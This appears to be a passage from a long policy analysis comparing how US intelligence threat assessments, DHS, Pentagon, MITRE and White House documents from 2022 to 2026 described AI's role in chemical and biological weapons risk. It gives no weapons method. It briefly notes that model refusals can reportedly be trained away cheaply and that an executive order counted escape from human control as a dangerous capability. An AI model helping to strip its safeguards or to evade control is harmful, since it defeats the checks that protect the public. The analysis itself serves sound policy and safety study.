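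Ekins came to doubt parts of the exercise. In the slides, he credits publication with drawing more attention to misuse, then asks whether the work should have been published and whether researchers should do such work at all. He also raises the concern that governments might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

### What changed in the annual report

The agencies publish the ATA in March but stop adding information to it in January, so the January cutoff shows roughly what the drafters could have known. ODNI announced the first two releases in its *2022 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) and in a press notice (ODNI, 2023).

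| Edition | Date on the report | Information used up to | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 February 2022 | January 2022 | 8 March 2022 |
| 2023 | 6 February 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| 2024 | 5 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 |

The U.S. Intelligence Community finished the 2022 edition before the commentary on the drug-discovery experiment appeared, although the conference talk had taken place the year before. By the 2023 edition, the commentary had been public for ten months and Ekins had spoken to officials in at least three countries, but the section on technology still did not mention chemical weapons. The Intelligence Community wrote that combining powerful computers, big data and machine learning could have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for military, commercial and basic research. It also discussed at some length the genetic data that China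 was collecting from its whole population and had obtained from the United States.

A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community added an example. It wrote that advances in AI were moving the technology into its "industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects and with unintended consequences. These ranged from deepfakes and misinformation to the development of "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons".

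The sentence doesn't indicate how likely AI-designed chemical weapons are. "Potentially" applies to the economic effects, and the weapons come at the end of a list of examples, without a "probably" or "could". Deepfakes, which are on the same list, were already common in early 2024, and the same section reports that Russia was making them. The agencies cited no case of anyone designing a chemical weapon with AI and then building it. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether they thought such a weapon was close or merely conceivable.

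People build weapons deliberately, so "unintended" makes sense only from the point of view of those who develop AI for other purposes. The sentence is therefore about what a useful technology might make possible, and the agencies did not name anyone who might want to use it that way. "New" also limits the claim, because it suggests substances that did not exist before rather than more people being able to make the old ones.

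The sentence is in the section on disruptive technology. The same edition has a separate paragraph on chemical weapons, where the agencies judged that their use "could increase in the near future". They based this on the use of such weapons by states and other groups over the previous decade, including the Syrian military's attacks on its opponents and assassinations by North Korea and Russia. They thought more governments might use chemical weapons against dissidents, protesters or refugees. Their reasoning did not involve AI. The killings involved agents that states already had, and the obstacle to further killings was more political than technical.

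Elsewhere in the technology section, the agencies called generative AI "a means for discovering and designing novel technologies". They then described in two detailed sentences how it helps Chinese drug research, where models predict how a possible medicine will behave in the body and so save laboratory work on dead ends. This came close to explaining how a new chemical weapon might come about, because a model that can predict harm in order to avoid it can also help someone look for it, which was the point of the 2022 experiment. The agencies did not make that connection and mentioned the danger only in a phrase.

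Some of the other changes between the two editions point in the opposite direction.

| Subject | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What governments and companies struggle to do as AI and biotechnology spread | shape norms, protect privacy and "prevent dangerous outcomes" | shape norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics" |
| Example of a threat from converging technologies | none | advanced drones |
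| AI and chemical weapons, in the technology section | no mention | "new chemical weapons" as one possible consequence |
| What advances in biology "could enable" | novel biological weapons that are harder to detect, attribute and treat | "novel biological threats" |
| Section that covers biological weapons | health security | weapons of mass destruction |

The opening warning about AI and biotechnology became milder in 2024, because it no longer mentioned "dangerous outcomes". The judgement on biology also lost its detail. Apart from the new phrase about chemical weapons, little in the text suggests that the agencies had grown more alarmed about technology in general.

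### Biological weapons without AI

In its short 2024 paragraph on biological weapons, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea can probably still make disease agents and toxins and use them as weapons. It added that fast-moving technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses could enable new biological threats. Its four examples, which did not include AI, were bioinformatics (the use of computing to study biological data), synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing.

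The U.S. Intelligence Community had given the same four examples in the same order a year earlier. The drafters probably carried the list over, as they had done with the sentence on genome editing after 2016. Bioinformatics could be read as covering AI, since researchers in that field regularly use machine learning, but a list that stayed the same while AI changed so quickly is poor evidence of a new judgement about AI.

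The section on technology comes closer to an official judgement on AI-biology convergence. In both years the agencies named AI and biotechnology together as the fields of greatest interest. They wrote that the convergence of emerging technologies was "likely" to create breakthroughs, which "could" lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats, meaning threats that let a weaker opponent hurt a stronger one.

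The agencies used "likely" for the breakthroughs but only "could" for the threats that might follow from them. A breakthrough might be a new vaccine, for example. Their only example in 2024 was advanced drones, followed by a point about stealth materials for aircraft and other equipment. Drones would have been a strange choice if the agencies had been thinking mainly of engineered disease. The passage is compatible with concern about AI and biological weapons but does not express that concern.

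The 2024 edition could also have raised the subject in its chapter on China, where the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that the country probably has capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. The corresponding part of the 2023 chapter had covered only nuclear weapons. The agencies also wrote in the 2024 chapter that the Chinese military was studying AI for uses such as missile guidance, finding and identifying targets, and autonomous systems. The two passages are about a page apart, and the agencies drew no connection between them.

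The omission of AI is most striking in the passage on terrorism. The agencies wrote that terrorists would stay interested in chemical, biological and radioactive materials, and that extremists of various kinds were still sharing instructions "of varied credibility" on social media and internet forums for making toxic or radioactive weapons from widely available materials. Hundreds of millions of people had access to chatbots by January 2024, and this passage was an obvious place to mention them if the drafters believed that chatbots could correct bad instructions.

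The agencies may have made no such remark because they had no evidence that terrorists were using chatbots this way, or because different teams wrote the passages without consulting each other. Some agencies may have wanted a stronger sentence and failed to persuade the rest. The format would have allowed them to publish a disagreement, but they published none about AI and weapons. The same edition does record one about the origin of Covid. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought natural exposure to an infected animal most likely, the FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory incident most likely, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. That dispute was already public and Congress had taken a close interest in it, which may be why the agencies spelled it out.

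### Where the chemical wording may have come from

The agencies gave no source for the words "new chemical weapons". The most likely source is the 2022 experiment, but this is an inference. The experiment was the best-known public case of AI designing chemical weapons, and officials in several departments had heard about it directly. The details also match, since the software had proposed new substances and came from a company with no hostile purpose, and the agencies used the phrase just before discussing AI in drug research.

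The main difficulty with crediting the experiment is that the agencies could have used it in the 2023 edition but did not. Something else seems to have helped persuade them over the following year. Chatbots had become a subject of everyday political debate, and other parts of the government, including the White House, were writing about AI and weapons in their own documents. The agencies may also have had secret reporting, or a drafter may simply have wanted a vivid second example to go with computer viruses. None of these possibilities rules out the experiment, which could have reached the drafters through any of the officials Ekins met.

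The experiment probably played some part, but nobody outside the agencies can say how large. If it was the agencies' only source, their only evidence was a list of predictions from a computer model, and a writer who cited both the experiment and the ATA would be counting the same evidence twice. The WMD Commission had found this kind of circular sourcing in the reporting on Iraq. If the agencies had separate evidence, the sentence would deserve much more weight, but readers could know that only if the agencies said so.

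### The testimony and the headlines

Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2024 edition to the Senate on 11 March. The Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing record (2024) also lists the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the State Department's intelligence chief. A director can go further at such a hearing than the agreed text, as Gabbard did on cyber threats two years later.

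In her prepared remarks, *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, Haines (2024) left out the half-sentence on chemical weapons and did not mention biological weapons. She mentioned AI twice. She listed it among the technologies that China's president was counting on for economic growth. She also said that AI let foreign governments and groups trying to influence elections produce believable false content without mastering a language. This was urgent because more than 60 elections were due around the world that year.

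Haines had to fit China, the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Gaza, drug trafficking and a plea to renew an expiring surveillance law into a short opening statement, so leaving a subject out does not mean she thought it unimportant. The statement does show that disinformation was her most pressing concern about AI in March 2024. Members of Congress had other concerns. At the next day's hearing of the House Intelligence Committee (2024), the committee's opening remarks listed AI and biotechnology among the fields in which China was buying or stealing American know-how.

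Most press coverage followed Haines's emphasis. TIME reported on AI as a tool for spreading disinformation before the presidential election. CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) focused on the speed of the technology's development, which fairly reflected the section's first sentence.

Taylor (2024), writing for the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, went further, reporting that the ATA conveyed concern that AI and biotechnology could expand access to weapons of mass destruction. In their passages on technology and on weapons, the agencies had written about new kinds of threat but had not judged that AI would let more people obtain such weapons. In practice, a new agent in the hands of a state that already has chemists and laboratories is a very different problem from a familiar agent in the hands of someone who could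 never have made it before. Other parts of the government were by then warning about the second problem in their own documents, so it would have been easy to assume that the intelligence agencies had done the same.

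## 2023 to 2024: other parts of government state the link to biology

The claim that AI lowers the barrier to biological weapons entered official American documents between August 2023 and October 2024. The Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) each addressed it separately, mostly in policy papers. None of these texts was a coordinated judgement of the intelligence community. The DHS intelligence office did publish two assessments in this period, but in the first it linked AI to new chemicals, not to disease.

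### The Pentagon and the DHS intelligence office in 2023

The Department of Defense published its first Biodefense Posture Review in August 2023. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, had ordered it after the pandemic to identify the biological threats American forces might face over the next 10 to 15 years. The review dealt mainly with how the armed forces should prepare. According to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2023), the 54-page document covered AI along with Russian biological weapons, laboratory accidents and drug-resistant bacteria.

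*The next pandemic may be AI one* (Bellard, 2023), a personal blog post, quotes what is apparently the review's main passage on the subject. The Pentagon wrote that big data, AI and genomic modification "have the potential to significantly influence" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. It added that adversaries could use the science behind new medicines to develop new or enhanced agents. The Pentagon came closest to discussing lower barriers when it remarked that automated biology facilities and 3D printing could make a weapons programme smaller and open more routes to one, a point about equipment rather than AI.

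The officials who presented the review did not emphasize AI's link to biology either. The think tank CSIS hosted the launch, and in the transcript, *The Department of Defense’s Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review* (2023), the moderator suggested that AI might be one of the field's tipping points. Deborah Rosenblum, the assistant secretary who had co-led the review, replied by talking about "revolutionary technologies" and the convergence of disciplines, but did not name AI.

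The review is a policy report, though the department's own intelligence agencies may well have helped with the pages on foreign weapons programmes. Those pages could also draw on an earlier official finding, as Asha George, who directs a private commission on biodefence, reminded the launch audience that the State Department had already reported active offensive programmes in Russia and North Korea. The passage on AI cites no comparable source. Rosenblum said that discussions at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had helped in choosing the review's questions.

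Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a much more direct claim to Congress that summer. He told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools available then could fill in some of them. In the testimony, which Bellard also quotes, he called this a medium-term risk and wanted action by 2025 or 2026. Amodei was already making the argument about barriers, and his company made and tested such tools itself.

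In September, the DHS intelligence offices published an agency assessment, the *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023), which looks ahead to 2024. It covers CBRN threats in one box of text, which states that the growing connection between AI and scientific research, "especially in biotech", raised the potential for people to create "novel chemical compounds" dangerous to public health, on purpose or by accident. That statement starts from biology but ends with chemicals, and it gives no term of likelihood. The assessment does give one for the wider threat, judging that deliberate use of CBRN weapons against the United States "will likely be limited".

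This box is another possible source for the half-sentence on "new chemical weapons" in the 2024 ATA. It came out five months before the date on that report, so the ATA's drafters would have had access to it. It also concerns new substances and allows for accidents, much as the ATA mentions unintended consequences. But the DHS analysts named no source, and they may themselves have had the 2022 drug-discovery experiment in mind. In that case, the box would be an intermediate source between the experiment and the ATA, and would add no new evidence.

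Elsewhere in the assessment, DHS was more worried about AI in disinformation and cyber attacks, the only uses of AI mentioned in its executive summary. In one of its examples, a news site controlled by the Chinese government used generative AI in April 2023 to spread an old false story that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons.

### A definition in the order of October 2023

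The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, put the idea of a lowered barrier into law-like language for the first time, in its definition of the powerful general-purpose models that the government wanted to monitor. A model could qualify by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by helping with powerful cyber attacks, or by being able to escape human control.

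Biden's definition sets out what would count as dangerous, but he did not assert in it that any existing model gave non-experts such help. The wording also covers models that refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary from CNAS, a security think tank: anyone with access to a model could train away its refusals for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

Biden also commissioned two studies, though neither was an intelligence estimate. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, DHS had to assess how AI could enhance CBRN threats, identify the riskiest types of model, and recommend oversight and safety tests. The Defense Department had to ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a separate study of AI and biological risks.

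### What the biosecurity centre's contractor found

The NCBC, the intelligence centre for biological threats, had meanwhile commissioned a report from MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the government. LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) finished *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* in February 2024, the same month that appears on the cover of the ATA. It contains the clearest statement about barriers and biology by anyone linked to the intelligence community in this period. They wrote that AI "shortens timelines and lowers barriers", and so widens the range of threats and of people who could pose them, but they thought it "highly unlikely to provide dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor".

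LaLonde and colleagues found that chatbots were easy to use but in some circumstances helped research no more than a web search. They found that biological AI tools were harder to use but achieved more, and singled out a serious risk that someone might use these tools to redesign the proteins a pathogen uses to attach to its host. Skilled users therefore stood to gain most. LaLonde and colleagues thought a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would still hinder most people.

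LaLonde and colleagues also distinguished three types of agent. A traditional agent has been weaponised before or is naturally suited to use as a weapon, and in principle an individual with basic microbiology skills and access to the pathogen could grow it. An enhanced agent has new properties, such as resistance to a vaccine, and requires expertise in genetic engineering. A novel agent does not exist in nature and requires advanced science and a great deal of money. In their scenarios, an amateur and a terrorist group look for a traditional pathogen, a disgruntled graduate student tries to enhance one, and only a state attempts to create a novel agent.

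The study covers making an agent but not spreading it, which past programmes found difficult. It also describes the technology as of early 2024, and it recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year because the technology was moving so fast. That advice was sound, and the comparison between chatbots and web searches in particular is weak evidence about later models.

The MITRE paper was not an intelligence judgement, however close its sponsor was to the analysts. MITRE stated on the first page that its findings were not an official government position and that publication did not imply endorsement by ODNI. The phrase "highly unlikely" is a small further sign, because it mixes the two sets of terms in the directive on analytic standards and appears in neither. Still, the NCBC paid for the work and specified its subject, so its staff were taking AI and biology seriously by early 2024,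 whatever they concluded.

### The Homeland Security report of 2024

The report that Biden had ordered from DHS did the most to establish the claim. DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned it to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office rather than its intelligence office, which had written about AI and chemicals a few weeks before the order. The weapons office does mostly practical work. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that it trains and equips police and federal officers to detect dangerous materials and sends out mobile detection teams about 200 times a year.

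Callahan's staff finished the report in late April 2024. DHS announced it on 29 April in a press release, DHS (2024), but at first published only a fact sheet. The full 24-page text became public on 21 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

#### Whom the office consulted

Callahan said her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and universities. Mayorkas's list in the report adds the Department of Energy and outside firms that evaluate models. Neither named an intelligence agency. Callahan said her office then sent its findings around the rest of the government "pretty extensively and repeatedly". At least one intelligence analyst probably saw a draft, but even commenting on a draft would not amount to agreeing to a judgement.

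The office had a reason to find a large threat. Congress had nearly let the office's legal authority lapse while the staff were writing the report, and Callahan told the podcast that the report demonstrated the office's value. But she repeatedly said in public that the present danger was smaller than she had expected, which suggests that she resisted this incentive.

#### Present risk and future risk

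The office wrote in the report that more capable and more widespread AI tools "may lead to significant changes" in the threats to the country over time, by affecting the means, accessibility or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes this and explains the reasoning. Public AI tools could make it easier for hostile people to get information on how to compose, develop and deliver a chemical or biological weapon, but those people would still need a laboratory. The office thought they might get around this by using "cloud labs", which carry out experiments on instructions sent over the internet and might let a customer stay anonymous.

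It also criticized domestic regulation, as is appropriate in a policy report. It said that known gaps in American regulation of biological and chemical security, combined with AI, "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research results, whether intended or not.

On 1 July 2024, Callahan said that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and that she wanted standards in place before it did. In an earlier interview, in May 2024 (FedScoop, *DHS official*), she said that something might pass from the computer screen into real life in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. She hoped it would still be hard even then. This is the most specific forecast that any official involved made in public, but she gave no probability and described the type of event too loosely for anyone to score the forecast.

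In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an interview with Nover for the news outlet GZERO, Callahan said AI was "going to lower barriers to entry for all actors", but that physically creating a weapon "remains hard" and that she was "more sanguine" after studying AI more deeply. Her two positions are compatible if AI first makes knowledge easier to get and only later makes the practical work easier. She added that any such attack has a low probability and a high impact.

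The press was less careful about tenses and verbs. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) called the report a "stark warning". *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024), an ABC News story published the same day as the fact sheet, presented a possibility as a prediction.

| Who | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| DHS weapons office, quoted by Bloomberg Government | report of April 2024 | AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" |
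| Barr | 29 April 2024 | AI "will make it easier" to plan and carry out CBRN attacks |
| Bloomberg Government | 24 June 2024 | AI "can make it easier" to use catastrophic weapons |
| Callahan, to the Washington AI Network | 1 July 2024 | AI "has not yet made" such a threat easier to create |

A reader who saw only the ABC story would have had no idea that the official in charge thought nothing had changed yet.

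#### Evidence and disagreement

The evidence Callahan described in her three interviews was what experts and companies had told her staff. She cited no experiment that had measured uplift, no captured plan and no known attempt to use AI for a weapon. The closest she came to a measurement was to repeat a comparison already in circulation. "They say" that using ChatGPT is like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and there was "some discussion" that later models would be like a graduate student. The comparison is useful, but the amount of help would depend on the user, since an undergraduate would help a chemist very little and a complete beginner perhaps quite a lot.

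FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that one of the office's recommendations was for the government to develop test questions for language models and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". The request implies that the government did not yet have agreed tests with results.

Callahan's comments on disagreement among experts were mostly about method. She said all the developers wanted to prevent misuse, but some had hired chemists and biologists while others relied on their ordinary safety teams. The office treated this variety as a risk in itself. It also made several proposals for building consensus among specialists in national security, public health and animal health, so those groups presumably did not agree yet. Callahan did not describe any dispute about the size of the danger, though experts could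 well have disagreed about it, given how much Amodei's warning to the Senate differed from MITRE's finding on unskilled users.

Most of the remaining recommendations would restrict access. The office proposed excluding data on what makes a pathogen or chemical harmful from public databases that developers use for training, and asking suppliers of the riskiest tools to check who their customers were. It also proposed preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Callahan asked for no new regulation at first, preferring voluntary commitments and existing law on exports, investment and intellectual property.

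### Was there an intelligence judgement behind it?

Nothing that DHS or Callahan said in public points to an intelligence assessment. The weapons office is outside the intelligence community, so its document is a policy report. Callahan's interviews are one official's account of that report.

The best counterargument is that Callahan knew more than she said. She told Nover that she did not want "to give away too many secrets in terms of where the threats are", and an official in her post would have had access to classified reporting, which she may have used as background. But a secret about where threats are need not concern AI, and her public explanation for concentrating on chemical and biological weapons was that information about them was already on the open internet, where developers could collect it for training, while most nuclear research was on closed networks. The Department of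 Energy was writing a separate classified report on nuclear threats and AI.

In the report, the weapons office also recommended including AI-specific CBRN topics in the regular sharing of intelligence and threat information with other federal agencies and with states and cities, which suggests that the intelligence agencies had not been treating the subject as routine. The DHS intelligence office is specifically responsible for passing such information to states and cities. Five days after the report came out, that office's head appeared before a House subcommittee. According to the hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Persistent Challenges* (2025), the chairman and the senior Democrat opened by talking about terrorism, foreign governments, the border and the office's own past failures, and neither mentioned AI or biological weapons.

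Company warnings, by contrast, can be traced through the whole sequence. Amodei testified in the summer of 2023, Biden's order defined the same kind of danger that October, and DHS then consulted all the major developers, whose staff had good reason to repeat their earlier warnings. The testimony, the order and the DHS report may therefore reflect one opinion rather than three independent confirmations, though this is only a suspicion. The weapons office also spoke to many people outside the companies, and Callahan came away less worried than Amodei, which would be unlikely if her staff had simply copied his view.

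In October 2024 the DHS intelligence office published its next yearly assessment. The scope note, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by the Department of Homeland Security* (2025), names the Office of Intelligence and Analysis as the author, so this too is one agency's assessment. The office judged domestic extremists and criminals to be the most likely CBRN attackers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This ranking doesn't mean that an attack was likely, but it matters for the argument about barriers because such people usually have no support from a state laboratory and would gain most if AI could replace training.

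The office's predictions about generative AI were fairly cautious for a 2024 government document. According to MeriTalk, it expected criminals and hostile governments to use the technology to "incrementally enhance" their malware and other hacking tools, and it was also concerned about synthetic media.

### Testing the models

By then the government had begun to arrange its own tests. During 2023 and early 2024 it had relied on the developers, who had promised the White House to check their models for CBRN and other serious risks. Some developers asked Callahan's office to look at their work. Her report advised against government red-teaming of private models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses, and proposed giving the companies guidelines and benchmarks so they could do it better themselves.

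The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2024, according to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*. On 24 October, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI (White House, 2024) and told the institute to test at least two of the most advanced models, with the developers' consent. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and the ability of systems to act on their own, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law.

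Biden divided the more specialised testing by type of threat: cyber went to the National Security Agency (NSA), nuclear and radiological to the Department of Energy, and chemical and biological to DHS. The NSA was the only intelligence agency with a lead role, and it did not cover biology. Energy and DHS both contain intelligence offices, but Energy's nuclear work went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* adds that the NNSA would help coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats.

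Some of the tests on biology would be secret. The Department of Energy, DHS and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to write a plan, in consultation with the Defense Department, for "future classified evaluations" of whether advanced models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. According to a summary from the Center for Health Security (2024), the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". To find out whether a model can help with a dangerous pathogen, testers may have to ask it for that help and perhaps try out its answers. To outsiders, doing this in a secret laboratory would look much like the weapons work that an international treaty forbids.

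The word "future" means that in October 2024 the government was still planning its classified tests on biology. It was also still planning its public guidance. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists among the institute's tasks a guide on how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. A year after Biden had defined a dangerous model as one that substantially lowers the barrier, officials had not yet settled how to determine whether a model did so. Earlier statements about the barrier, including those in the DHS report, therefore rested on expert opinion and on developers' own tests.

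Some results became public when the US and UK AI Safety Institutes issued joint reports on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Each report included a section on biological tasks. Both were technical evaluations by civilian bodies, and the intelligence agencies did not sign either.

The memorandum also has a classified annex, which Biden described in the public text as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex may give the intelligence agencies tasks related to biological weapons. But such an annex contains instructions, and even an order to collect intelligence on AI and biology would show only that the White House wanted to know more.

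### What became of the policies

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its definition based on the barrier for non-experts, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the revoked order with Trump's later Executive Order 14409. In the later order, Trump kept to voluntary tests and partnerships with companies but concentrated on cyber attacks and critical infrastructure.

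The National Security Memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum. But its 210-day deadline for the plan on classified biological tests fell on 22 May 2025, four months after the president who had requested the plan left office.

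## The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 ATA connects AI with biological weapons, whether in the pages on technology and weapons, terrorism or individual countries. The agencies dropped their half-sentence about AI and "new chemical weapons" in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency separately told Congress in May 2025, and again in April 2026, that new AI tools for biology were improving the capabilities of US adversaries.

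### 2025: a report arranged by adversary

The March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment is organized by who poses the threat. It covers drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finally cooperation among those four countries. The 2024 edition had general sections on disruptive technology, which contained the phrase about chemical weapons, and on weapons of mass destruction, which contained the warning about "novel biological threats". The 2025 edition dropped those sections, leaving no obvious place for either statement. Both statements may have been left out because of the new layout, and not because the intelligence agencies had changed their assessment.

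AI and biotechnology appear mainly as fields that China wants to lead. The agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They said it uses AI for smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, scientific innovation and "intelligent weapons", and thought its military probably planned to use language models for fake news and other deception. On biotechnology, they focused on China's plan to expand its domestic bioeconomy to $3.3 trillion that year, cheap genetic sequencing, and the state's growing control over the country's gene banks.

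The judgements on chemical and biological weapons are separate, and the agencies made them country by country:

- China "most likely" has capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare.
- Russia's threat is expanding. Its institutes are still developing such weapons and ways to deliver them, and its forces "almost certainly" continue to use chemicals in Ukraine.
- Iran "very likely" aims to continue research on chemical and biological agents for offensive purposes. Its military scientists have studied chemicals that sedate people or cause amnesia, and that can also kill.
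- North Korea keeps its capabilities and may use them in a war or a covert attack.

In their judgement on China, the agencies replaced the previous year's "probably" with "most likely". The new term is not in the directive's table of likelihood terms, so a reader cannot tell whether the agencies had become more certain. None of the four judgements mentions AI. All four concern governments, which can hire scientists and build laboratories without a chatbot's help.

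The pages on terrorism changed more. In 2024 the agencies wrote that terrorists remained interested in chemical, biological and radioactive materials and that extremists were sharing instructions online. They left this out in 2025. The closest passage was about al-Qa'ida's branch in Yemen, which had relaunched its *Inspire* guide with directions for making bombs and placing them on airliners.

### 2026: AI gets its own section

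The agencies restored the general sections in the 18 March 2026 edition. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, describes three broad parts: the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors", which include weapons of mass destruction. AI has its own section under technological challenges. It is far more prominent than in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), although the agencies left out its use for disinformation. The report now had two natural places to link AI with biology, the AI section and the part covering weapons of mass destruction, so its layout could no longer explain any failure to do so.

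In the AI section, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". The agencies seem to have had missiles, aircraft and software in mind, not biological weapons. The sentence is in a passage on the advantages of leading in AI. It follows a remark about how AI has influenced targeting in recent wars, and it goes on to cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. The agencies added that such uses carry risks, but the one they specified was "AI autonomy", the risk that machines might act without enough human control.

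The section on weapons of mass destruction has one sentence on new biology. The agencies wrote that advances in biotechnology, "including bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing", could lead to novel biological threats. They had listed the same examples in the same order in 2023 and 2024, but this time they added that the advances could also lead to a safety failure that releases a pathogen by accident. The sentence does not name AI, although bioinformatics can involve it and the agencies had just given AI its own section.

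In the sentence before the warning about biotechnology, the agencies wrote that state programmes are pursuing technologies such as new industrial processes and bioenergy sources, which may also help in making agents that attack crops, materials or people. The warning therefore seems to be about state programmes too, though its wording could also cover others.

The agencies said more about those state programmes than they had in 2025. They thought adversaries probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because those adversaries believe the United States and its allies have them. Most such states built the weapons for small operations such as targeted killings, but some have recently pursued or expanded large stocks for battlefield use. China, North Korea and Russia can probably make and use "traditional" pathogens and toxins, which a state's own microbiologists can produce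 without AI. North Korea is also still pursuing agents that cause highly infectious or contagious disease.

In 2023 the agencies warned that advances in biology could enable weapons that were harder to detect, attribute and treat, but they cut that detail in 2024. In 2026 they made a stronger claim, that states with chemical and biological programmes "are developing" capabilities designed to have those effects. They did not refer to AI in making this claim.

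The agencies wrote about lower barriers in both years, but on other subjects. In 2025 they wrote that independent producers had entered Mexico's fentanyl trade partly because a few people with basic laboratory equipment can make the drug. In 2026 they used the phrase "lower barriers to entry" for space, where cheaper launches and satellites have let more countries and groups take part. They could point to newcomers in both cases, but they made no such argument about biological weapons.

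| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and weapons | "new chemical weapons" as one possible unintended consequence | "intelligent weapons" among China's uses of AI | AI has "the potential to aid in weapons and systems design" |
| Advances in biotechnology | could enable "novel biological threats" | no general judgement | "could lead to novel biological threats" or accidental releases |
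| States that can make biological weapons | Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, "probably" | separate judgements on the same four | China, North Korea and Russia, "probably"; Iran had kept its intention to do research before the war of 2026 |
| Terrorists and chemical or biological weapons | still interested; instructions shared online | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| AI and biological weapons together | no link | no link | no link |

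### What the director told the Senate

Tulsi Gabbard presented both editions. Her first opening statement, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (Gabbard, 2025), mentions AI once, in a list of industries in which China aims to compete that also includes biomanufacturing and genetic sequencing. She did not mention chemical or biological weapons. She said that "even the traditionally weakest of actors" can acquire new capabilities from available technology, which could include engineered disease but describes drones and ransomware at least as well.

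A year later, AI took up much more of Gabbard's text. Her prepared Senate statement, released by ODNI (2026), repeats the phrase about weapons design, which the ATA had used in a passage on advantage. Gabbard instead linked weapons design and AI's use in targeting to "the risk and likely threats that could manifest on the battlefield". Using both "likely" and "could" leaves the probability unclear, but "battlefield" shows that she meant weapons used in combat. A few paragraphs later she warned that "advancing chemical and biological warfare capabilities" were a growing threat, but she did not connect this warning to her point about AI.

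She described a cyber attack in August 2025 in which the attackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions by threatening them over their data. She gave no similar case for chemistry or biology. She also counted at least three Islamist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 plotters whom the police had stopped, but she linked none of them to a chemical or biological weapon.

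### The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the link

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces, gives its own yearly assessment to a House armed services subcommittee. The May 2025 edition, *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025), lists several technologies with both civilian and military uses, among them computational biology, gene synthesizers and "AI/machine learning". Jeffrey Kruse, the agency's director, wrote that they "have the potential to be applied" to military purposes, including biological and chemical weapons. He added that several new open-source AI tools for computational biology had become available around the world since the previous year, and that these "improve" adversaries' dual-use capabilities in chemistry and biology.

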